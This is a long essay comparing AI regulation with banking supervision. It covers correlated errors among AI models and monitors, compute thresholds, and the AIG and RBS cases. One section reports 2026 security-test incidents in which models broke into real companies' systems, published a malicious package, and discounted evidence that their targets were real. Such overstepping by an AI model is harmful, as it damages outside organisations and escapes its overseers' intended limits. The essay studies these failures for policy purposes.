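Developers increasingly use AI models to check the work of other models, because having people check it all would be too slow and expensive. Suppose two models inspect software that contains 10,000 faults, and each misses 5 per cent of them.

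| | Independent checkers | Checkers with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the first checker misses | 500 | 500 |
| Faults the second checker misses | 500 | 500 |
| Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | 5% | 60% |
| **Faults that both miss** | **25 (0.25%)** | **300 (3%)** |

Each checker catches 95 per cent of faults when tested separately, so separate tests would show no difference between the columns. Adding a second, independent checker cuts the number of missed faults by 95 per cent, but adding one that shares the first checker's blind spots cuts it by only 40 per cent. As a result, 12 times as many faults get past the pair with shared blind spots.

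A less accurate model can be the better second checker. Suppose the first checker misses 5 per cent of all faults. If a second model missed 10 per cent of all faults, but only 20 per cent of those the first checker missed, then 1 per cent of all faults would get past both.

Software engineers encountered correlated failure long before they had AI tools. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently to the same specification would rarely fail together. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

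### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
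|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models will tend to share more mistakes than random guessing would predict, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes matched, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and similar designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. It builds on an older formula that compares how often two models' results match with how often they would match by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results match 82 per cent of the time. If they actually match 91 per cent of the time, the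 formula gives:

(0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A score of 0 means the models' results match no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always match. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answers the models chose and how confident they were. They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with others in its group from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

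Newer models show the pattern too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In the two-checker example, the correlation is:

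(0.03 − 0.05²) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.58

So 60 per cent was a realistic figure for leading models from different companies, at least on this kind of task.

Hossain and colleagues also estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompt styles each. Its average error correlation was 0.21, so it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were worth 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that nine judges from seven model families together provided about two votes' worth of information.

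Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Variety can therefore reduce accuracy when the more unusual judges are also worse, although on a second, harder dataset the mixed panel did better, at 71.3 per cent against 68 per cent.

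The highest correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison probably overstates how alike the models are, because every forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an event surprises everyone, and because the human figures came from different questions.

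#### Shared blind spots or hard questions

Models may also fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards using a method from educational testing that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. Once they allowed for difficulty, the correlations shrank a great deal, and some turned slightly negative. Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 study of the same leaderboards, so he is partly correcting his own earlier work.

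But the method has to infer difficulty from the models' own results. If all the models share a blind spot, it will label the questions it affects as hard, and the blind spot won't show up in the figures. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. Those models seemed almost unrelated, although they probably shared much of their training and design, and the correlations between them appeared only as the researchers added other companies' models. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

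Hossain and colleagues tried to separate the effect of shared blind spots from that of difficulty, which they measured using the weaker models. Adjusting for difficulty left the correlation among leading models almost unchanged on one dataset and reduced it from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. This is evidence for shared blind spots, though weaker models may be poor guides to what stronger ones find hard.

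Under either explanation, 3 per cent of faults get past both checkers, but the remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the models miss the same faults because of how they learned, a model with different training might catch them. If the faults are hard for every model, the developer needs a better checker, or perhaps a person who knows the subject.

Most of these studies tested exam questions and judgements about text, where a shared mistake does little harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* provides the nearest evidence on deliberate attacks, citing research which shows that inputs designed to fool one model can also fool others with a similar structure. An attacker could therefore practise on a freely available model before trying another developer's.

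### Where shared errors come from

Some models share errors because they derive from the same base model. Developers often adapt one that someone else has trained. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds vision to a related language model, gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Among models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base design raised this rate by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6.

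Links between models aren't always public. Kim and colleagues found that when a Google model and one from another company, Writer, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87 per cent of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. The figure doesn't prove that one model came from the other. But an official who placed each model in a tier separately would have no reason to compare their mistakes, and so wouldn't discover the similarity.

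Errors can also spread through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation from distorting their results. This excludes distillation within a company, but a developer can also distil a rival's model, so some of the similarity they measured may still have come from distillation.

Similar training data is a plausible cause, but researchers have found it hard to isolate because many developers train on much the same public text. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors on rough numerical estimates. Errors were not noticeably more similar among models from the same family, which is what one would expect if the cause were text used to train all of them. But the wording of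 the questions could have produced the same pattern. The paper's check of the answer key suggested that mistakes in it were not the main reason.

The evidence conflicts on whether training methods make models' errors more alike. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues used reinforcement learning to give three small models extra training in judging answers, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This result makes that method a less likely cause of correlated errors, but it provides little evidence about the far longer training that leading developers use.

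#### Many users and one provider

When many organisations use the same model, they can all fail together, even if that model is nothing like its rivals. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which one company trains a model, others adapt it, and a bank or hospital uses it. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and the bank or hospital may not know about weaknesses that companies further up the chain keep confidential or haven't noticed. Some risks appear only when the parts are combined.

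Kim and colleagues simulated a milder case in hiring, in which up to 20 firms rank the same applicants and each interviews its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20 per cent got none.

Under the AI Act, each maker of a CV-sorting product will have to assess only its own product. An applicant whom all 20 products reject might not show up as a problem in any of those assessments. The simulation did not separate out applicants who deserved rejection. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere. It gives more weight to the objection that relying on one algorithm throws away information that a variety of judgements would provide.

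### Shared evaluators

Evaluators can also cause correlated failures, and some evaluators are AI models. Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges of other models' answers and found that all nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. A large model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model as 67 per cent correct, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The bias remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. If several developers used the same judge to test for safety, they could all miss the same faults.

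#### The security tests of 2026

Human evaluators can also cause the same failure in several models. In 2026, security tests by Irregular, a company that assesses frontier models before release, led models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google to enter real organisations' systems.

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but the test machines were online. In one exercise, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online, broke in and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

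There is good evidence that the four developers' incidents had a common cause. OpenAI (2026) described the same combination of unintended internet access and a duplicated name, and said Irregular had told it of related incidents at other laboratories in the same testing environment. Meta said an error by its testing partner had given its model internet access, according to CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) identified that partner as Irregular. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular confirmed that the same security issues caused this, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

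The accounts differ on how much the incidents had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario. Anthropic describes three scenarios, only one of which involved the duplicated name. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. All three scenarios had the unintended internet connection, so that is the best-supported common cause.

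Other incidents that summer had different causes. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after using a previously unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the organisers had deliberately switched on internet access.

The set-up was the common cause in Irregular's tests, but the models' behaviour also mattered. Anthropic's three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini also stopped once it had determined that the systems belonged to real companies. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational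 failure than an alignment failure. In a further assessment that September, it judged that its models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. There are too few cases to tell whether models from different developers share that tendency.

Assigning a risk tier to any one of these models would not have revealed the weakness in Irregular's tests. The developers also disclosed their incidents separately, starting with Anthropic on 30 July and ending with Google on 18 September, so an official monitoring only one company would have seen only part of the pattern.

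This kind of failure was hard to find even within one company. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it found them only in late July, when the Hugging Face break-in prompted it to search 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs had gone wrong, or about one in 23,500. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

Tests like these help developers decide which safeguards a model needs. If a shared evaluator's tests made models look less capable than they were, several developers could put their models in too low a safeguard tier at once. There is no sign that this happened at Irregular, whose error made the tests too realistic. But if it did happen, a developer could not tell from its own model's tier.

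### Banks that share an AI supplier

Financial authorities have begun to warn that AI can expose many banks to the same danger. In December 2025, advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks across the financial system, warned of shared exposure to AI. The European Central Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, issued their own warnings in 2026.

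Suppose three banks decide which loans to approve using software from three different companies, and all three products run on the same AI model. A supervisor who reads each bank's list of suppliers separately would see nothing unusual. An outage of the model could stop lending decisions at all three banks. A subtler fault could lead them all to make too many of the same kind of bad loan, and they might not find out for years.

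This is a shared exposure, as mortgage bonds were before 2007, but it can be harder to trace. A bank can look up which bonds it owns, but it may not know which model a supplier's product uses or when the developer last changed that model. Reed and colleagues note that British financial rules hold firms and their senior managers responsible for such risks, on the assumption that firms and managers can foresee and control them.

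The warnings are about possible failures, as no banking crisis has yet started with a shared AI model. The warnings mainly concern users depending on the same supplier, so the studies of correlated errors support them only indirectly. Those studies matter more for a bank that buys from two AI developers and counts on one to catch the other's mistakes.

### Contagion, patches and single catastrophes

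AI models don't lend one another money, so failure can't spread between them through unpaid debts, the most familiar form of contagion. But the ten banks didn't need to lend to one another to fail together, and ten products built on one model wouldn't need to either. AI systems can also affect one another without any financial link. During the AI Security Institute's test, according to OpenAI, its GPT-5.6 Sol model found and reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. The incident was minor, but it shows that one system can exploit another's security lapse.

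A model is also much easier to repair than a bank's balance sheet. A bank with £95 million in bad mortgages can't replace them overnight, whereas a developer can correct a flaw in its model for all its customers at once. The security tests partly support this argument, because Irregular could fix the problem in its own environment without waiting for four developers to retrain their models. But somebody has to notice the flaw first, which took about three months in this case. A developer's fix also can't reach copies that users have downloaded and run themselves. And when models from separate developers share a blind spot, each developer has to find and fix it.

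A more serious objection is that one AI model might cause a catastrophe alone, which makes joint failure the lesser worry. In the earlier example of six models with independent risks of 1 per cent each, the chance that at least one would fail was 5.9 per cent. If a shared cause made all six fail together or not at all, that chance would fall to 1 per cent. When even one failure would be intolerable, correlation between the models reduces the chance of catastrophe, as long as each model's own risk stays the same.

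I think this is right about rival models, and it differs from banking, where society can usually absorb one failure but not ten. But each model's own risk may not stay the same, because it depends partly on other models. A developer might rely on two AI monitors to block dangerous actions and expect 0.25 per cent to get past both. If the monitors have the blind spots in the two-checker example, 3 per cent will get past, and the developer will have underestimated the danger twelvefold, even though no other company's model is involved. A shared evaluator could also make all six estimates of 1 per cent too low. For the worst harms, then, the most worrying correlations are those between a model and its monitors, and between the tests that different developers rely on.

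## Thresholds and what falls outside them

Officials can look for shared weaknesses only among the firms or models they watch, and every ranking leaves some out. A ranking has a perimeter, the legal boundary around what a supervisor oversees, and usually one or more thresholds, which are cutoffs on a measure such as a bank's assets or a model's training compute.

A ranking can miss danger at these edges in three ways. A firm or its riskiest business can fall outside the perimeter. A firm can move an activity across a line to get lighter rules. Or thousands of firms can each rank too low to get attention but together do a great deal of harm. All three happened in banking before 2007, and they could happen under AI rules too.

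### AIG and its savings bank

The insurer AIG had more than $1 trillion in assets at its peak. A London-based unit, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller takes regular payments and promises to cover the loss if a bond or loan defaults. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), the unit's swaps covered $527 billion of debt in 2007. Just 125 of its roughly 44,000 contracts drove its losses, which came mainly from swaps on bundles of mortgage-linked securities.

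Hardly any of this debt had defaulted when AIG needed rescuing. The unit recorded its first loss from a default, of $15 million, in the last quarter of 2008. But by then its customers had demanded tens of billions of dollars in collateral because the securities had fallen in value. Government help for AIG eventually reached $182 billion.

By the U.S. Treasury's count, 20 states and more than 130 foreign governments oversaw parts of AIG's insurance business, but none of them covered its swaps. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the official US crisis inquiry concluded that deregulation had barred the states from treating swaps as insurance, which would have required AIG to hold adequate capital against them.

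That left the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency that supervised savings banks, or "thrifts". It oversaw the whole AIG group only because AIG had opened a savings bank in 2000. Michael Finn, one of the agency's regional directors, testified that the bank had $1.1 billion in assets, about a thousandth of the group's (*Statement of Michael E. Finn*, 2010). The OTS was legally required to keep the parent company from harming the savings bank, and the swaps unit had never done business with the bank. Finn added that Congress had never asked the OTS to watch for risks to the whole financial system, and that the agency had never had "that authority or those aspirations".

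In January 2007 the French banking regulator accepted the OTS's supervision as equivalent to Europe's own. This exempted the London unit from most British and European oversight, but gave the OTS no new powers.

In March 2009 the acting director of the OTS, Scott Polakoff, told Congress that the agency had not foreseen how much risk the swaps concentrated in AIG. He said it should have made AIG stop selling them before December 2005, when the unit itself decided to stop selling the subprime kind. CBS News reported that he admitted the OTS had "focused too narrowly" on some parts of the business and "relied too heavily" on history to judge future risks.

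The OTS told the Congressional Oversight Panel that AIG's swaps were outside its authority, but it did examine the unit that sold them. In March 2006 it told AIG's board about weaknesses in stress testing, and a year later it asked for another review of the unit's financial models. It also admitted that it had not grasped how complex the business was. Extending its authority to cover the swaps would not have given it a better understanding of them.

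A regulator with clearer authority did somewhat better. In mid-2007 the Texas insurance department found that AIG's life insurers were lending securities and investing the cash they received in mortgage bonds. State regulators demanded monthly reports and worked with AIG to shrink the programme, which fell from $76 billion to $58 billion by September 2008 but was still far too large when the run came. Texas also told the OTS about the problem in November 2007, but the OTS did not follow up.

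Gaps in American regulation don't explain the whole crisis either. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey* (2011), which disagreed with the inquiry's main findings, pointed out that large financial firms also failed in Iceland, Spain, Germany and Britain. Those firms had different and often stricter regulators.

### Assets moved off the balance sheet

Banks were regulated, but the rules required them to hold far less capital against some assets than others. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) studies conduits, which are separate companies that banks set up to buy mortgages and other loans. A conduit typically bought assets that would take three to five years to pay off, and raised the money by borrowing for 30 days or less. Investors lent to it because the bank that set it up promised to repay them. This kind of borrowing doubled from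 $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

Suppose a bank must have £5 of capital for every £100 of mortgages. If it keeps £30 million of mortgages on its own books, it needs £1.5 million of capital. If it moves them to a conduit and gives the kind of guarantee most banks used, it needs at most a tenth of that, or £150,000. A 5 per cent fall in the mortgages' value costs the bank £1.5 million either way, because it has promised to repay the conduit's lenders.

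A bank got the lighter treatment only if its guarantee excluded assets in default. Banks got round this by defining default with slow-moving measures, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. The conduit's short-term debts almost always fell due before its assets met that definition.

In August 2007 investors stopped renewing their loans to conduits. Investors with the usual guarantee got all their money back. Acharya and colleagues estimated that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the conduits' assets lost 5 to 15 per cent of their value.

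The paper also gives good evidence that banks did this to save capital. Growth in conduits stalled in 2001, when regulators were considering higher requirements for the guarantees, and picked up in 2004, when they decided against a large increase. Banks with less capital relative to their assets used the guarantees more. Spain and Portugal did not allow the lighter treatment, and banks based there sponsored no conduits.

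Spain closed this gap by changing the capital rules. A better risk score for each bank would not have closed it, because the banks were following the existing rules.

### Tens of thousands of mortgage brokers

American mortgage brokers took borrowers' applications and arranged loans that lenders funded. *Mortgage Brokers and the Subprime Mortgage Market* (El Anshasy, Elliehausen and Shimazaki, 2004) reports that about 44,000 brokerage firms originated roughly 65 per cent of all US mortgages in 2003. The average brokerage therefore arranged about one mortgage in 68,000. A supervisor who ranked firms by impact would have put nearly all the brokerages at the bottom.

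*The Role of Mortgage Brokers in the Subprime Crisis* puts mortgage brokers' combined share of subprime mortgages at about 65 per cent. Brokers who sent loans to New Century, the failed subprime lender, earned an average of $5,300 for each loan it funded. The lender put up the money, so a broker could profit from a loan that later went bad.

Lending had also moved towards firms with lighter oversight. In Massachusetts, banks and credit unions originated four-fifths of mortgages in 1990 and only a fifth in 2006, Governing reported. Mortgage brokers and mortgage companies originated the rest. A ranking of banks would have missed all of these firms, including large ones such as New Century.

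No regulator could have watched 44,000 brokers closely, but none needed to, because a rule that lenders must check borrowers' incomes, for instance, would have covered every broker's loans. According to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*, the crisis inquiry concluded that the Federal Reserve was the one body with the power to set prudent standards for mortgage lending, and called the Fed's failure to do so "pivotal".

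#### What to do about low-ranked firms

Most firms that a risk-based regulator oversees are low-risk. In *When risk-based regulation aims low*, Black and Baldwin (2012) asked why regulators need to deal with these firms at all and used a survey to classify how they do so. In a second article with the same main title, they offered a framework for choosing how to intervene, a step between analysing risks and taking formal enforcement action. Its core is a matrix called GRID (Good Regulatory Intervention Design), which sorts sites or activities by the nature of the risk and the nature of the firm. A broker who has misunderstood the rules may then need only a clear leaflet, while one of the same size who invents borrowers' incomes needs a visit.

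Britain's FSA already did a little of this through its projects on industry-wide themes. But a low score could also go out of date. Black and Baldwin noted in earlier work that few regulators recorded whether they expected a firm's risk to rise or fall. Canada's banking regulator did, and it also made its supervisors estimate how soon the change would come. That would help with a small firm growing fast, but less with many small firms that each stay the same size.

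### Training compute as a proxy for capability

The legal thresholds for AI models are 10²⁵ operations of training compute in the EU and 10²⁶ in California and New York. Lawmakers chose compute as a proxy for capability, but it becomes a worse proxy every year as developers find ways to get the same capability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

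Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer could reproduce the ability two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, still just over the EU's threshold. If it falls 60-fold a year, the developer would need about 2.8 × 10²² operations, about 360 times below the threshold. Because these estimates are so far apart, nobody can say with much confidence how often lawmakers should lower a threshold.

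Models are also getting cheaper to run. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about 25-fold on another. Some costs fell much faster than 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

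A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as developers build bigger ones. Epoch AI estimated that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. It projected around 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models. Many of these models will be well behind the frontier by the time officials review them.

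Outsiders can't count exactly how many models were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, the two figures needed for a rough estimate of training compute. Epoch AI searched for these models partly by looking for benchmark scores as good as those of models already known to be above that threshold. This method is sensible, but it infers compute from capability, while the law uses compute as a proxy for capability.

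### Getting the capability with less training

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) studies how governments could regulate AI models while they are running. It describes four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model, or use a great deal of compute when the model runs.

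Distillation, a common way of reusing existing work, trains a small model on material supplied by a larger one. The large model may be well above the threshold while the small one is below it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that distillation separates what a model can do from the size of its own training run. The small model's low training compute is therefore a poor guide to its abilities.

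#### Compute at run time

A model can also make up for less training by working longer on each problem. Suppose it solves a hard problem in 5 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a correct answer, 100 attempts give a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The real figure would be lower, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. But falling prices make the method more practical. At 30 cents an attempt, 100 attempts cost $30, and at 0.04 cents an attempt they cost 4 cents.

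Ansari notes that the main threshold rules count only the compute used in training. In his illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes heavy use of run-time compute. Only the first model would meet the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends counting run-time compute as well. An official could measure training compute once, but run-time compute can change with every request, and a developer doesn't know in advance how long its customers will let a model work.

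#### Changes by other companies

Other companies could fine-tune a model after its developer has finished with it, to teach it new skills or remove its safeguards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a companion paper to *Beyond Training*, estimates that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 1 per cent of that is 3.6 × 10²³, or about a 28th of the EU's threshold.

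A company that builds on another developer's model can also connect it to software tools and give it a memory, which may add a good deal of capability without any training. This makes it hard to say what officials should assess. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, compared AI with medicines, where a regulator can require tests and refuse approval. They argued that such a system needs an identifiable product. A model that other companies keep modifying fits less well than a drug, whose molecule stays the same after the tests.

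Regulating all of those companies may not be the right response either. Ansari cites a proposal by Williams and colleagues to begin by giving them voluntary guidance and placing duties on the original developer. This is a reasonable start if the developer runs the model on its own computers, since it can monitor use and cut off a customer. It works much less well for a model that anyone can download. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

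#### How far this resembles conduits

In both cases, a company can reduce the number that triggers its duties without reducing the risk or capability. The evidence that companies did this to avoid regulation is much stronger for the banks, because conduits grew or stalled as the capital rules changed. Developers have commercial reasons to distil models and use run-time compute, and would probably do both even without a threshold. An official therefore can't treat a small training run as a sign of evasion.

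Banks lost money on their conduits, so they had at least some reason to be careful. But if someone uses a distilled or modified model in an attack, most of the harm falls on people other than the model's original developer.

### Models used only inside the company

A developer can use a model for its own research and software long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Ansari cites Pistillo's conclusion that the EU's AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in much detail how the duties would apply while a model is running. On that reading, the regulatory perimeter is in the right place, but it is hard to see what happens inside it. An internal model has no customers to complain about it, and outside researchers can't test it.

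Drugs are easier for officials to monitor than frontier AI. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a company can hardly develop and sell a new medicine in secret, because it needs clinical trials, hospitals and insurers. A large training run is also hard to hide from the company that supplies the computers, but a developer can much more easily hide what it does with the finished model.

Companies' own tiers can have the same gap. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models at its "Critical" level. Keeping a model in-house lowers some risks, since strangers can't ask it for help with a weapon, but it does less to prevent a model from acting against its makers' wishes. One of the Anthropic models in the 2026 security-test incidents was unreleased, although it was also the one that stopped.

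An official who assessed only released models would be somewhat like the OTS, which understood AIG's savings bank much better than its London unit.

### Minor uses on a very large scale

Most AI systems fall in the AI Act's lower tiers, just as most firms fell in the FSA's low band. A hypothetical customer-service chatbot might give wrong advice about refunds in one conversation out of 1,000, costing the customer £20 each time. A shop with 10,000 conversations a year would mislead 10 customers, who would lose £200 between them. Across 50,000 such shops, 500,000 customers a year would lose a total of £10 million.

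The Act requires the chatbot's maker to design it so that customers know they are talking to a machine. The Act does not move the chatbot to a higher tier when 50,000 shops use it, because the tier depends on what the system is for. Each customer is also harmed so little that few would bother to complain, and a regulator who investigated one shop would find almost nothing.

Harm should be weighed against benefits, because almost anything popular looks dangerous if only its total harm is counted. The same chatbots gave correct advice in nearly 500 million conversations, and human staff make mistakes about refunds too. The case for acting is stronger when the errors repeatedly affect the same people, such as those who write in a minority language, or when the companies selling chatbots profit from those errors.

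Moving every chatbot into the high-risk tier would be as wasteful as sending an examiner to every mortgage broker. A regulator could instead sample conversations from a few hundred shops, much as the FSA ran its themed projects, and look for recurring errors. If most of the shops used the same model, its developer might be able to correct the advice for all of them at once. Brokers had no common supplier, so small AI harms may be easier to deal with in this respect.

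### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure. They argue that it is easy to check and available before training starts, so officials can use it to decide which models deserve a proper assessment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Sara Hooker, one of the best-known critics, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Ansari accepts much of this criticism but still considers thresholds necessary as a first screen. Ansari also cites a more sympathetic paper by Pistillo and colleagues, which pairs thresholds with capability tests and monitoring after release.

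A filter's value depends on how many dangerous models it misses and how many harmless ones it sends for testing. Both numbers can rise over time, as in this invented example.

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| New models | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Models above the threshold | 40 | 200 |
| Dangerous models | 10 | 50 |
| Dangerous models above the threshold | 9 | 25 |
| **Dangerous models missed** | **1** | **25** |
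| **Tests for each dangerous model found** | **4.4** | **8** |

In the first year the filter saves 960 assessments and misses one dangerous model. By the third year officials have five times as many models to test and still miss half of the dangerous ones. Raising the threshold would reduce the testing but miss more dangerous models, and lowering it would do the reverse. Officials would therefore need a second way to find dangerous models, such as the Commission's power to put a model in the top class even when it is below the compute threshold.

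The filter works best on new dangers. If an ability appears first in the largest models, officials who test those models carefully will learn about it before it spreads to cheaper ones. Judging by Epoch AI's figures for consumer hardware, they might have up to a year to prepare. Those figures come from general benchmarks, so a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or slower. Once cheap models have the ability, a threshold on training compute can do very little to contain it.

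The defence also assumes that models above the threshold get a real assessment, and the Commission's 36 evaluators can't assess many models thoroughly. A supervisor's mandate can also be too narrow, as it was with AIG. With $1 trillion in assets, AIG would have been above any size threshold a government was likely to set. The OTS examined the group every year, but its legal duty was to protect a savings bank with a thousandth of the group's assets.

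## Relying on firms to assess their own risk

Even when the right firms are regulated, a supervisor has to find out how risky they are, and the easiest way is to ask them. A bank's staff know its borrowers and built the models that value its securities. An outsider might need months to learn as much about a single bank. Asking is also cheap, which mattered to the FSA. The National Audit Office's 2007 review put the FSA's running costs at about £270 million a year, or roughly £9,000 for each firm it regulated.

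If every bank reported half its true chance of failure, the supervisor would underestimate the danger but still rank the banks in the right order. The order can go wrong when some banks understate their risk more than others. Suppose Bank A has a 3 per cent chance of failing but reports 1 per cent, while Bank B has a 2 per cent chance and reports it accurately. If the banks are the same size, the supervisor will score B as twice as risky as A and watch B more closely, even though A is more likely to fail. Bank A's managers may not have lied; they may just not have looked very hard for problems.

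### The regulatory dividend

From 2006 the FSA also began to reward the firms it trusted, through a regulatory dividend. Well-run firms that "engage positively and openly with us" could expect benefits such as lower capital requirements, less frequent risk assessments, more reliance on their own managers or a lighter programme of improvements. The dividend was part of a shift from detailed rules to broad principles, which left senior managers to work out how to meet those principles.

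RBS earned the dividend in its 2006 interim review and again in its 2007 full review. Two years before the first award, it had stood out among the big banks for how often and how strongly it resisted the FSA's enquiries. It had refused to let supervisors meet its non-executive directors individually. Supervisors had considered ordering an independent review of the bank's top-level controls but dropped the idea, partly because a group of directors assured them that the board did challenge the chief executive.

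The FSA set out to repair its relationship with RBS. Its supervision director held a "clear the air" meeting with the bank's chief executive in October 2004, and the manager who took over the supervision team in August 2005 had improving relations as an early objective. In 2006 the chairman of RBS made better relations with the FSA one of the chief executive's formal performance objectives.

Relations did improve. RBS gave earlier notice of events such as staff changes, and its chief executive began to phone the FSA regularly. In October 2006 supervisors decided that this was enough to close their concern about the bank's governance and to grant the dividend. They still weren't getting all of the bank's board papers, although a former director said the FSA had never formally asked for the full set.

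The "regulatory dividend" was lighter supervision for banks that were open and cooperative. In 2011 the Financial Services Authority called the whole concept flawed and potentially dangerous. Its rules already required every firm to be open and cooperative, so the dividend could reward a bank for meeting the minimum standard. The dividend also reduced supervision whether or not the bank's business had become any safer. The reviewers suspected that a staff shortage contributed to the decision to grant it to RBS, since overworked supervisors had a reason to find a bank trustworthy.

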